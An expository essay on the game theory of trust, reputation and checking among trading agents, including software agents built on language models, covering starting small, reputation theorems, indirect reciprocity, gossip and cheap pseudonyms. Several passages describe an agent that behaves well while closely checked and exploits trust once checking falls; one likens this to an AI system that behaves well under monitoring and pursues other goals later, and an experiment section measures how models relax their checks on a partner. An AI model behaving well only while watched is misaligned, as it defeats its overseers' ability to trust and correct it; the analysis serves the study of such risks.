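Buyers can also begin with small jobs and offer larger ones as the record grows. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives it doesn't know. The second agent becomes credible by repeatedly performing useful services, and at some point it may benefit from exploiting that credibility. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, models two partners who jointly set the stakes while unsure of each other's motives, and studies an equilibrium in which the stakes start small.

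Increasing job sizes more slowly can expose an impatient seller sooner. Compared with no deal, a seller gains *s* by delivering a job of size *s* and 2*s* by cheating on it. Delivering now and cheating on the next job is better for the seller than cheating now if the next job is more than 1/(2δ) times as large. For an impatient seller with δ = 0.4, that ratio is 1.25. If the buyer doubles the size each time, from 1 to 2, 4 and then a permanent 8, this seller delivers the first three jobs and cheats on the first full-sized one. The buyer gains 7 and then loses 8. If the size grows by only 20 per cent each time, which is below the seller's threshold, the seller cheats on the first job and the buyer loses 1. However, the slower schedule takes twelve steps to reach full size instead of three, so the buyer is limited to small jobs for longer even when the seller is honest.

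A patient strategic seller passes either test. At δ = 0.9, it delivers at every step and keeps delivering at full size. Starting small therefore removes the sellers that repeated play couldn't have kept honest anyway, and leaves both committed sellers and patient strategic ones. The buyer can safely offer either kind jobs within the limit of 9. But if it treats a seller's past deliveries as proof of commitment and offers one job far above that limit, a patient strategic seller will cheat.

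A trial period also discourages cheats from moving on to new victims. *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (Ghosh and Ray, 1996) studies a community of strangers who know nothing of each other's past conduct and can leave a partner at any time. Some are too short-sighted to cooperate. New partners test each other first and cooperate fully only if the test succeeds, so a cheat that leaves must be tested again. If the test yields nothing and the cheat finds a new partner at once, two rounds of testing are enough to deter it at δ = 0.9. It loses 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 over those rounds, more than the 1 it gained by cheating.

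Cooperation in this community depends on some agents being short-sighted. If everyone were known to be patient, new partners would have no reason to test each other, and an agent that cheated one partner could immediately start a full-sized relationship with another.

### Cooperation from a small doubt

The reputation theorems describe what happens when a strategic agent knows that others might take it for a committed one. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, applied this idea to contracts with a known last round, where backward induction otherwise leads to defection throughout. In their main model, one player thinks there is a small probability *p* that the other can only play tit-for-tat.

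Suppose the buyer has this doubt about the seller. Once the seller defects where tit-for-tat would have cooperated, everyone knows that it is strategic, and both defect until the end. With the payoffs used here, that defection gains the seller at most 2 over mutual defection. If the seller keeps playing tit-for-tat, the buyer can cooperate until the first defection and expect to gain at least *p* for each remaining round, less a fixed amount. The seller's total then never falls more than 3 below the buyer's. When enough rounds remain, the seller therefore gains more by continuing to play tit-for-tat than by defecting first.

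With these payoffs, the proof by Kreps and colleagues puts this point at 8/*p* + 2 remaining rounds, or 42 when *p* is 0.2. In a contract of 100 rounds, a strategic seller will therefore imitate tit-for-tat for at least the first 58. The buyer learns nothing from those rounds, so its estimate stays at 0.2. The bound is loose, so imitation may last much longer.

The buyer may cooperate even when it knows that the seller is strategic. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which the buyer knows this but the seller isn't sure that the buyer knows. The seller plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving the buyer, and the buyer plays along because it profits from the cooperation. An observer who saw the buyer pay in every round might wrongly conclude that it believed the seller was honest.

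The result depends on what people suspect. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Wolitzky, 2024), cites as one objection Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 finding that a theorist can support a wide range of outcomes by choosing which rare type of player to assume. A small chance of tit-for-tat supports cooperation, but a small chance of some other fixed habit may support a different outcome or change nothing.

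### A long-lived seller and many buyers

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) makes a prediction that depends much less on the choice of types. In its model, one long-lived player faces a sequence of opponents who each play once but see all previous play. If there is any chance that the long-lived player is committed to the action it would most like to promise publicly, then in every equilibrium a sufficiently patient player gets almost as much as if others believed the promise.

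For example, suppose a seller chooses the quality of each translation before it knows whether that day's buyer will order, and every later buyer sees its choice. The seller's payoffs are as before, and a buyer orders only if it thinks good work is more likely than not. Buyers initially think there is a 0.2 probability that the seller is committed to good work.

Whenever a buyer puts the chance of good work at one half or less and the seller does good work, later buyers at least double their estimate of the chance that the seller is committed. An estimate that starts at 0.2 can double only twice, to 0.4 and then 0.8, so at most two buyers decline if the seller always does good work. In *Reputation*, another set of lecture slides, Manea (2016) proves more generally that buyers put the chance of good work at *q* or lower in at most ln(*p*)/ln(*q*) rounds, where *p* is the initial probability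 of commitment. Starting from 0.2, buyers that needed to be 90 per cent sure of good work could decline up to 15 times.

If two buyers decline at the start, the seller gets nothing in those rounds and 2 in each round afterwards, which averages 1.62 at δ = 0.9. Every equilibrium must give the seller at least that much, since it could always choose this course. This rules out the folk theorem's worst equilibrium, in which no buyer ever orders and the seller averages 1. The more sceptical the buyers are, however, the more patient the seller must be for the guarantee to exceed 1. If buyers put the chance of commitment at only one in a thousand, up to nine of them can decline, and the guarantee falls to 0.77 at δ = 0.9, but it is still 1.83 at δ = 0.99. As *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out, the theorem relies on the long-lived player expecting to play for an arbitrarily long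 time.

Even then, Wolitzky notes, buyers don't necessarily learn that the seller is a committed type. Steady good conduct convinces them that the seller will behave well again, which is all the theorem needs.

The order of moves also matters. If buyers must order before the seller does any work, and none will order at first, an honest seller has no chance to show that it is honest. Levine and Fudenberg say their result must be modified for such games, because different strategies can produce the same observations.

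Wolitzky explains why the guarantee fails when the buyer is also long-lived, even if the seller is much more patient. Suppose the buyer places only small orders and the seller always delivers. The buyer may still suspect that the seller is following the rule "deliver until the buyer relies on me, then exploit it". No number of small deliveries is evidence against this, because a seller following the rule would make them too. Random variation can restore the guarantee. If orders are sometimes larger by accident, the buyer sees how the seller responds to situations that the buyer wouldn't have created deliberately.

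Reputation may not help two equally patient agents even when both want the same outcome. Wolitzky gives an example by Cripps and Thomas in which each agent gets 1 if both choose the same particular action and 0 otherwise. Each is committed to that action with a small probability. Patient agents can still be in an equilibrium where both average almost 0, because neither is willing to keep choosing the action long enough to convince the other.

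### Why reputations fade

In the market just described, everyone eventually sees the true quality of the work. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied what happens when buyers see only a noisy public signal of it. They assume that every signal is possible after every action, that buyers could work out a fixed action from enough signals, and that the seller would gain by departing from the committed action if buyers' behaviour stayed the same. Under these assumptions, if the seller is actually strategic, buyers' belief that it is committed falls to zero in the long run, in every equilibrium and at every δ below 1.

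Suppose good work passes a public test with probability 0.9 and careless work with probability 0.5. Buyers are 99 per cent sure that the seller is committed to good work, and they expect a strategic seller to be careless. One failed test lowers their estimate only to 95 per cent, because they attribute most failures to bad luck. The seller can therefore save effort now and then with little damage to its reputation. But these lapses slightly raise the failure rate, and buyers can detect the increase over a long enough record. Under perfect monitoring, a single lapse would expose the seller, so the fear of exposure can preserve its reputation indefinitely.

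This is consistent with the guarantee for patient sellers, because a seller can profit from its reputation for a very long time and still eventually lose it. Levine and Fudenberg fix the buyers' initial doubt and study what a sufficiently patient seller earns from the beginning, while Cripps and colleagues fix the seller's patience and study what buyers believe in the distant future.

Cripps and colleagues conclude that reputations last only if something keeps renewing the uncertainty. For example, the seller's type could occasionally change. Wolitzky reports that Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson showed in 2012 that a small constant chance of such a change restores a lasting guarantee. Buyers then never become so sure of the seller that a bad signal makes no difference, and a seller with a poor record can persuade them that it has improved.

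Buyers may also see only a seller's recent behavior, as in a model by Liu and Skrzypacz that Wolitzky describes. Each buyer decides how much to trust the seller, and the seller gains more from exploiting buyers who trust it more. In equilibrium, trust rises gradually after each betrayal, and the seller always cheats once its visible record is completely clean. A buyer should therefore be most worried when the seller's record is spotless.

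### A new agent behind an old name

People's characters usually change slowly, but the company behind a software agent can suddenly replace its language model, edit its instructions or sell the business, while the agent's name and record stay the same. The record then comes from a different agent than the one that will do the next job, and the buyer may see no sign of the change.

In the favourable case above, a strategic seller cheats in 10 per cent of rounds. Suppose that after each deal there is also a 2 per cent chance that a new agent takes over, with the same initial probability of 0.2 that it is committed. However long the clean record grows, the buyer's estimate of the probability that the seller in the next deal is committed never rises above about 0.85. If the chance of replacement is 5 per cent, the limit is about 0.65. Old deals lose their value as evidence because the agent that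 made them has probably been replaced.

Deliberate replacement is worse than this calculation suggests. An owner who plans to cheat has a special reason to buy a name with a good record, so the new agent isn't a random draw from the pool. A buyer of the agent's services that could verify which program it was dealing with would at least know when to start building trust again from scratch. Without that check, it has to treat an announced upgrade, or an unexplained change in style or speed, as a reason to return to smaller jobs.

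### Trust as reduced checking

A buyer that trusts the seller can save money by checking less, and Perret and colleagues use this saving to explain why trust might evolve. Their 2025 model extends earlier work by some of the same researchers from the prisoner's dilemma to other games. One strategy, trust-based cooperation, starts as tit-for-tat and checks its partner in every round, giving up some of its payoff each time. Once it has seen three more cooperative acts than defections, it checks only a quarter of the time and otherwise cooperates without looking. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently. A rival strategy, trust-based defection, cooperates until the checks become less frequent and then always defects.

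Two trust-based strategies, one of them designed to exploit trust, competed with tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection in a simulated population of 100 agents that tended to copy more successful strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy at intermediate checking costs. Adding both trust-based strategies raised the level of cooperation at every checking cost studied.

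The payoffs show why the exploiters didn't win. In this model, each agent earns 1 a round when both cooperate, 0 when both defect, and at most 2 when it cheats a cooperator. Each check lowers the checker's payoff by 0.25. Over 50 rounds, two trust-based cooperators earn about 46 each, while an exploiter defects about four times before a check exposes it and earns about 10 at most. If its partner checks only 4 per cent of the time, the exploiter defects about 21 times before it is exposed and can earn about 45, while two trust-based cooperators earn about 49 each. Perret and colleagues found that such infrequent checks reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but increased it in games with less to gain from cheating.

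Occasional checks can do better than constant ones when agents make mistakes. An agent that isn't checking doesn't retaliate against an accident, so it starts fewer feuds. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust-based strategies helped cooperation most when agents made errors in 2 to 3 per cent of their actions.

The translation game shows how much the buyer can reduce its checking. At δ = 0.9, a seller that cheats on an ordinary job gains 1 and loses 9 if the buyer finds out. If only a check can reveal a bad translation, the buyer must check at least one job in nine, at random, to keep a strategic seller honest. At 0.5 a check, this costs about 0.06 a job, compared with 0.5 for checking every job. But checking less also reduces the largest job the buyer can safely offer, from size 9 when it checks every job to 2.25 when it checks one in four. A buyer that has stopped checking can't safely offer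 a strategic seller any job.

So a fall in checking shows that the buyer trusts the seller, but it doesn't show whether that trust is warranted. In the model, agents reduce their checking of honest partners and exploiters by exactly the same amount. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well while its developers monitor it closely and pursues other goals afterwards. Their model makes two important simplifications. Agents can't adjust how soon or how much they relax their checking, and they never regain trust in a partner once they have lost it.

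### An experiment on six models

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) used the same idea to measure trust among language models. Four agents, A to D, are trapped in an escape room. Each knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and everyone still alive escapes when one agent submits all four correct answers. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently, or submit answers. A wrong submission kills the agent that made it. If nobody submits, the game kills one agent at random. Survivors keep their unspent coins.

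Copies of the model under test played A, B and C. D was a script whose answers Chen could make right or wrong. A, B and C never saw D's answer, but each could pay to solve D's puzzle itself, and the game's public record then showed whether its answer matched D's. If an agent died after submitting a wrong set, that was another sign that D might have made a mistake.

Models differ in how cautious they are with strangers. Chen therefore measured each model's trust by how many fewer checks it made per game than a version of itself with no memory of earlier games.

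| Model | Checks per game without memory | With memory, D always right | With memory, D wrong in first game only | Share of checks aimed at D: without memory → after first-game failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% → 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% → 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% → 28% |
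| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% → 22% |

When D was always right, the four more capable models reduced their checks by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed its number of checks. GPT-5.4-mini reduced its checks by a smaller amount, which is reported as statistically significant in Chen's main results but not in the appendix.

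When D failed in the fourth and fifth games, after three good ones, Opus and Sonnet increased their checks again. Opus averaged 2.5 checks a game, compared with 1.3 when D was always right, and Sonnet averaged 2.9, compared with 2.2. After a failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed many more of their checks at D, while Opus and Sonnet spread theirs over the whole team, and Sonnet checked no more in total than when D never failed.

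The timing of failures mattered too. Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its later checks at D when D failed in the first two games, but 24 per cent when D failed in the first and fifth. For Opus, the shares were 53 and 37 per cent. An agent that only counted failures would treat the two records alike, and one that suspected D might have changed would probably give more weight to the recent failure. Chen suggests that the models remember a short story about D, and that two failures in a row make a more convincing story of unreliability.

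Checking too much lowered scores in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score in every condition, and in the runs where D failed, 99 per cent of its deaths came in rounds when nobody submitted an answer. But Chen's rules punish hesitation with death, so the result doesn't show that models in general check too much.

The fall in checks is less clearly a measure of trust in D. Multiplying the number of checks by the share aimed at D suggests that, for each of the four capable models, less than a third of the fall came from checking D less. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was about a twentieth. Most of the fall was in checks on the other copies of the same model. Agents with memory may also have learned to coordinate and finish games sooner, which would leave less time for checks. One Opus agent noted that everyone was escaping in a single round. Chen argues that greater skill at the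 puzzles can't explain the results, because the puzzles were equally easy in every condition, but this doesn't rule out better coordination. The differences between conditions do show that D's record affected the models' behaviour, but their size is uncertain because each model had only five runs with a reliable D and ten with each pattern of failures.

The script also had nothing to gain from wrong answers. D answered on a fixed schedule regardless of what the others did, so its failures resembled incompetence more than betrayal. Chen acknowledges that an interactive partner might produce different results. To test whether the models can tell an honest partner from one that waits for a chance to cheat, an experimenter would need a D that profits from wrong answers and starts giving them once the others stop checking.

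## Reputation among agents that rarely meet twice

Withholding future jobs deters cheating only if the two agents are likely to meet again. In a market of 10,000 agents that meet at random, an agent with δ = 0.99 will play 99 more rounds on average after the current one, and has about a 1 per cent chance of meeting its current partner again. A cheated agent will almost never get to retaliate, so other agents have to punish the cheater.

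Economists model such markets with random matching. In each round, the agents form random pairs, and each pair plays the prisoner's dilemma once.

### Punishment without records

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when agents see only what their own partners do and can't recognise those partners later. Under what economists call a contagion strategy, each agent cooperates until a partner defects against it, and from then on defects against everyone. If one agent cheats, its victim defects against the next partner, that partner does the same to the one after, and defection spreads until the cheat rarely meets a cooperator.

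A cheat that keeps defecting gets 3 from each partner that still cooperates and 1 from each of the others, while honest agents get 2 a round. Cheating therefore gives a higher payoff if the cheat expects cooperation in more than half of its rounds, with later rounds weighted by δ. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, but defection takes longer to spread through a larger population.

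| Agents in the market | Lowest δ that deters a permanent switch to defection | Expected rounds at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.965 | 29 |

*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) explains that the patience needed for cooperation depends on the logarithm of the population size. Multiplying the population by 1,000 only doubles the number of rounds that agents must expect to play. But for any fixed level of patience δ, punishment comes too late to deter defection in a large enough population.

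The threat also has to be credible. An agent cheated in the first round may prefer to keep cooperating for a while, because that slows the spread of defection. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) solves this by making the punishment milder. For example, everyone can return to cooperation when a public random signal tells them to. If the signal comes so often that agents are only barely deterred from defecting first, they will be willing to defect once defection has started to spread, because there is less cooperation left to protect. Restarting also limits the damage from accidental defections, so cooperation survives small amounts of noise.

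Contagion is harder to sustain when only sellers can cheat. A buyer that receives one bad translation in a large market should conclude that it met one bad seller and the next will probably be honest. It then has no reason to stop buying, so the punishment doesn't spread. Wolitzky describes a solution by Deb and González-Díaz, in which cheating during a long opening phase has no consequences until the phase ends. A buyer that receives its first bad translation after that phase can believe cheating began long ago and has already spread widely.

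### A few agents that always defect

Ellison warned in 1994 that one "crazy" player who always defected would ruin contagion strategies. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that the problem affects every strategy in a large anonymous market. If each agent has a small, independent chance of being a constant defector, then in a large enough population almost everyone defects in every equilibrium, however patient the agents are.

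To prove this, suppose a strategic agent switches to constant defection. The market then behaves exactly as if it had contained one more constant defector from the start. Nobody knows the number of constant defectors, and 101 is almost as likely as 100, so the switch barely changes how much cooperation the agent can expect. But the agent gains 1 in every round in which it would otherwise have cooperated. In equilibrium no agent can gain by switching, so strategic agents must already be defecting almost all the time.

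With the payoffs used here, Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound implies that if each of 10,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of being a constant defector, strategic agents cooperate in at most about 16 per cent of rounds. With a million agents, the limit is about 1.6 per cent. The argument requires uncertainty about the number of defectors. If everyone knew that there were exactly 100, one more would make a detectable difference. In a market of software agents, where some programs are always likely to be faulty, nobody will know the exact number.

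If the same pairs meet often and names are visible, each agent can play grim trigger separately with each partner and ignore the rest of the market. If pairs rarely meet, Wolitzky reports that agents that always defect destroy cooperation even with visible names. Each round, an agent learns only what its current partner did, so it needs a number of rounds proportional to the population to keep track of everyone. By then, punishment comes too late to deter defection.

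An earlier version of the paper, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, points out that communities can avoid the problem by splitting into smaller groups, but they then lose some gains from trade. The other remedy is more information. Wolitzky describes a model in which partners tell each other their opinions of everyone else before they act, which makes cooperation possible again. This would be far more practical for programs than for people, since two programs could exchange 10,000 ratings in a moment before each deal.

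### How many partners must know the record

In indirect reciprocity, agents cooperate based on reputation, helping those who have helped others. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), for example, every agent has a good or bad reputation, and its partner sees that reputation with probability *q* and otherwise assumes that the agent is good.

Let cooperation lower an agent's payoff by *c* and raise its partner's by *b*. An honest agent gains *b* − *c* a round compared with mutual defection. A constant defector gives up nothing, but receives *b* only from partners that don't see its bad record, or (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Honesty pays better if

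*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

In the translation game, more than half of an agent's partners must therefore know its record. That figure comes from comparing long-run averages. But a cheat also profits from its good record in the round when it first defects, and the market may end before the cheat suffers much punishment. Allowing for both, *q* times δ must be at least *c*/*b*, so at δ = 0.9, *q* must be at least 0.56. If every partner sees the record, δ must be at least 1/2. This is the same threshold as for two agents that always play each other, so a record that everyone can see makes up completely for never meeting the same partner twice.

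### Punishing a cheat without looking like one

The calculation assumes that an honest agent can refuse to help a cheat without damaging its own record. That assumption fails under image scoring, the simplest rule, because cooperation improves an agent's reputation and defection worsens it, whoever the partner was. Suppose buyer B sees that seller A has cheated someone and defects against A. The next agent to meet B sees only that B defected, and treats B as a cheat too.

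Standing rules judge an agent's action partly by its partner's reputation. An agent can therefore defect against a partner with a bad reputation and keep its own good one, which *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls justified punishment. Simple standing and stern judging are both standing rules, but only stern judging gives an agent a bad reputation for cooperating with a partner that has one.

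| What a good agent does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a good partner | Good | Good | Good |
| Defects against a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Cooperates with a bad partner | Good | Good | Bad |
| Defects against a bad partner | Bad | Good | Good |

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) showed how serious B's problem is in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*. In the translation game, an agent gains 1 by defecting, whether its partner cooperates or defects. If a recorded defection lowers B's future payoff by more than 1, B cooperates with everyone, including known cheats. If the loss is less than 1, B defects against everyone, including honest agents. In both cases B treats good and bad partners alike. If everyone does this, a bad record has no consequences, so all agents defect. Cooperation is possible only if the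 loss is exactly 1, which makes B indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and this indifference is as fragile here as it was between two agents with private signals.

The result changes if cooperating with a cheat lowers an agent's payoff by more than cheating an honest partner raises it, because defecting is then more attractive against cheats than against honest partners. But the difference has to be large. If cheating an honest partner raises an agent's payoff by 1, records of an agent's own actions can robustly sustain cooperation only if cooperating with a cheat lowers its payoff by more than 2.

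### When a simple record is enough

Standing rules require a lot of information. To judge how B treated A, an observer must know A's reputation, which depends on the reputations of A's earlier partners, and so on. Clark and colleagues found that an observer needs only a record of what the agent and its partner each did in the same deal.

In this strategy, two agents in good standing cooperate, and any pair that includes an agent in bad standing defects. An agent falls into bad standing if it defects against a cooperator. Suppose A is in bad standing and B is in good standing. When they meet, both defect, so B's record shows a mutual defection and B stays in good standing. After enough mutual defections, A can return to good standing. If agents stay in the market for a long time and recording errors are rare, almost everyone cooperates.

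The record can omit even the partner's action if agents can decline a deal. An agent that declines gets 1, which is less than the 2 from an honest deal, so no agent gains by declining an honest partner. Agents can therefore punish cheats by refusing to trade with them, and the record can ignore these refusals and count only acts of cheating. A record of the seller's own conduct is also enough if only the seller can gain by cheating, as in a market where sellers choose the quality of their work and buyers decide whether to order. Much of what agents buy from one another is sold this way. A record of each agent's own conduct is insufficient mainly when both sides can cheat and neither can decline the deal.

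More detail can make a record less useful. Wolitzky describes a model by Bhaskar and Thomas in which lenders see what a borrower did in each of its last *T* loans. A default from exactly *T* loans ago is about to drop off the record, so lenders have no reason to refuse that borrower. This shortens the punishment to *T* − 1 loans. The same argument then applies to a default from *T* − 1 loans ago, and so on until nothing deters default. Cooperation returns if lenders learn only whether the borrower defaulted at any point in the last *T* loans.

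### The oracle inside the models

All these rules assume that everyone who looks up an agent sees the same record. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes standard models in which a central authority assigns the new reputation after each interaction and the whole population adopts it. Agents in these models punish cheats themselves, so they need no enforcer, but they still rely on the central authority as an oracle.

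*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested the "leading eight" reputation rules without an oracle. Earlier work had shown that these rules, which include simple standing and stern judging, sustain cooperation when everyone agrees on reputations. In the 2018 simulations, each of 50 agents kept its own list of who was good or bad. Bystanders saw 90 per cent of interactions and misread 5 per cent of what they saw. Agents could follow the rule under test, always cooperate or always defect, and they tended to copy those who earned more.

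The benefit of cooperation was five times its cost. By the simple condition above, agents needed to know only one record in five, so knowing 90 per cent of them should have been more than enough. But with four of the eight rules, including simple standing and stern judging, the population spent more than 99 per cent of its time in constant defection. With a fifth rule, called judging, agents came to regard everyone as bad and cooperated with no one. Two other rules lasted for 24 and 30 per cent of the time. Only consistent standing did well, lasting for 89 per cent. Even when it was common, agents rarely cooperated more than 65 per cent of the time.

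To see why, suppose B misreads an honest act by A, decides that A is bad, and defects when they meet. Everyone else still thinks A is good, so agents that see B defect decide that B is bad and start defecting against B. Any agent that missed B's defection now sees them defecting against an apparently honest B. Under stern judging, such disagreements multiply until each agent's opinions of the others are no better than coin tosses. The four rules that failed almost completely also give a bad agent a good reputation for defecting against another bad agent. In a test population where a third of the agents always defected, followers of these rules considered between 31 and 50 per cent of those defectors good.

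### Restoring agreement

Agents can correct some of these disagreements by comparing opinions. In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (2023, final version 2024), Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin modelled how gossip produces agreement among agents that either consult a single source or exchange views with random peers. They also aimed to calculate how much gossip is needed for cooperation.

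Simple arithmetic suggests that the amount can be large. Suppose observers form opinions independently and each has a 90 per cent chance of thinking that A is good. Two observers then disagree about A 18 per cent of the time. If half of all observers adopt the view of a single source, both members of a pair have done so in only a quarter of pairs, and disagreement falls only to 13.5 per cent. To get it below 4 per cent, about nine observers in ten must adopt the source's view, which would make the source a trusted oracle.

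Gossip among peers avoids this, but it can lead them to agree on something false. If observers keep copying randomly chosen peers and learn nothing new, they will eventually all agree. If one in ten starts with a bad opinion of A, there is a 10 per cent chance that they all end up sharing it. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) applies gossip to agents built on language models.

Cooperation can also survive if observers consider several of an agent's actions and forgive some bad ones, as Michel-Mata and colleagues showed in 2024. Lab Manager magazine reported this method as "look twice, forgive once". If observers misread one action in twenty, an observer that looks at one action wrongly condemns an honest agent 5 per cent of the time. One that looks at two actions and condemns only if both seem bad makes this mistake 0.25 per cent of the time, so observers almost always agree about honest agents.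 The chance of approving of a constant defector rises only from 5 to about 10 per cent.

But strategic agents could exploit this leniency. An agent that cheats at random in one deal in four saves 0.25 a deal. Even an observer that makes no errors will see two bad actions only one time in sixteen, so the agent loses just 0.125 a deal in cooperation from others. Looking at more actions would help, if enough are available.

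Another approach replaces the labels "good" and "bad" with a graded score, so one misread action lowers an agent's score slightly instead of changing its label from good to bad. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) found that graded scores can stabilise cooperation.

### Why agents might not report

Gossip and shared records both depend on agents reporting what they saw. A victim already knows who cheated it, so its report mainly helps others. If reporting takes any effort, a strategic agent has no reason to do it unless it gets something in return. *Explaining the evolution of gossip* proposes that gossipers benefit because other agents, who care about their own reputations, cooperate more with them. This works only if agents know who gossips.

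A victim can even gain by staying quiet about a defection. Under a contagion strategy with permanent punishment, it will defect against its next partner anyway. It gets 1 if it warns that partner, because both then defect, and 3 if it stays quiet, because the partner cooperates. Wolitzky cites work by Lippert and Spagnolo and by Ali and Miller showing that temporary punishments can solve this problem, because victims still have good relationships to protect.

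Fear of retaliation also discourages honest reports. Wolitzky describes evidence from eBay in 2006 and 2007 that sellers often rated buyers shortly after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers bad ratings, probably to prevent retaliation.

The records that work best are especially vulnerable to false reports. Clark and colleagues note that an agent has no reason to lie if it reports only its partner's action and the report doesn't affect its own record. But when a record shows both agents' actions, mutual defection counts against neither of them, so a seller that cheated can clear itself by claiming that the buyer's credits were void. Clark and colleagues leave open how a society could get honest reports of both actions. A market could pay agents for truthful reports, but it must also guard against fake reviewers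 and cheats that return under new names.

If reports are unreliable enough, agents may stop using them. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent those of others. Players tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable. They could still rely on their own experience with a partner, but an agent that rarely meets anyone twice has almost none.

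Two agents that have never dealt with each other may still share an acquaintance. In a model by Karlan and colleagues that Wolitzky describes, the acquaintance vouches for a borrower, and a borrower that defaults puts the relationships connecting it to the lender at risk. Suppose a broker's relationship with the seller is worth 9 to each of them, and its relationship with the buyer is worth 4 to each. The buyer can then trust the seller with up to 4. If the seller could gain more than 4 by cheating, it could compensate the broker for losing the buyer, keep the broker's business and still make a profit. Karlan and colleagues tested the model with survey data on loans in two shantytown communities in Lima, and found that how useful a chain of acquaintances was depended largely on its weakest relationship.

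## Cheap and multiple identities

A record of past conduct helps a buyer only if the agent using the name is still the one that earned the record, and if its reviewers are separate parties. Software does not guarantee either condition. On many networks, an agent's name is a cryptographic key, which a program can generate or discard in a fraction of a second.

Whitewashing means dropping a name with a bad record and returning under a new one to escape the punishment for cheating. In a Sybil attack, one party operates many names that pose as independent agents, and it can use some of them to vouch for others.

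### The price of free names

Suppose everyone can see every record and honest agents cooperate with newcomers. In the translation game, an agent that always defects and takes a new name each round gets 3 a round, while an honest agent gets 2. Honest agents keep cooperating with the defector because its bad records belong to names it no longer uses.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation can survive this. Each payoff in their game is 1 lower than in the translation game. In every round, a share α of the agents leaves for good, the same number of newcomers arrives, and everyone can see each name's past actions. If names are permanent and agents stay long enough, full cooperation is an equilibrium. In this equilibrium, agents cooperate with newcomers and punish a cheat by defecting against it in the next round.

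When agents can freely take new names, the market could still deter cheating with a grim trigger, under which everyone stops cooperating permanently once any agent defects. But one faulty payment or one vandal would then end all trade. Under a milder rule, agents distrust newcomers only after a round in which an established agent misbehaved. In a large market, somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so newcomers would still face distrust nearly all the time.

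The arrangement that survives mistakes requires newcomers to accept worse treatment at first. When a newcomer meets an established agent, the newcomer cooperates, and the established agent defects with some probability *d* without harming its own record. Agents of equal standing cooperate with each other. A cheat that changes its name becomes a newcomer again and must accept the same worse treatment.

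Suppose a tenth of the agents leave each round, so an agent stays for ten rounds on average. An established agent that cheats another gains 1 immediately. If it returns as a newcomer, it has a 0.9 chance of meeting an established agent, which collects dues with probability *d*, and it loses 2 if dues are collected. It also gives up a 0.1 chance of meeting a newcomer and collecting dues itself, which would be worth 1. Returning under a new name therefore lowers its expected payoff by (1.8 + 0.1)*d* = 1.9*d*, and there is a 0.9 chance that it stays in the market long enough to bear this loss. Cheating stops being profitable when 0.9 × 1.9*d* is at least 1, so *d* must be at least about 0.585.

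Dues are wasteful because the established agent gains only 1 when the newcomer loses 2. The average loss per agent is α/(2 − α) a round, which lowers the average payoff from 2 to about 1.95 when α is 0.1 and to 1.82 when α is 0.3. This loss is small for the market as a whole, but it falls on newcomers, who expect about 0.95 in their first round, slightly less than they would get by not trading at all.

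Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large market with rare mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one that treats newcomers worse at first. Established agents must be better off than newcomers by enough to stop them from starting again under a new identity. This gap wastes least when someone else gains what newcomers lose, as when a new seller offers buyers a discount. Friedman and Resnick mention that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices. A trial period of small jobs wastes more because both sides forgo the larger job.

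An entry fee can replace the dues. With the same numbers, a fee of about 1.11 per name deters cheating on an ordinary job. But one fee has to suit every owner. Suppose some owners are so rich that a unit of money matters to them a hundredth as much as to the others. Deterring them takes a fee of about 111. The other owners' agents expect to gain only about 10 from their whole time in the market, so they won't join.

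### Why a network cannot count its members

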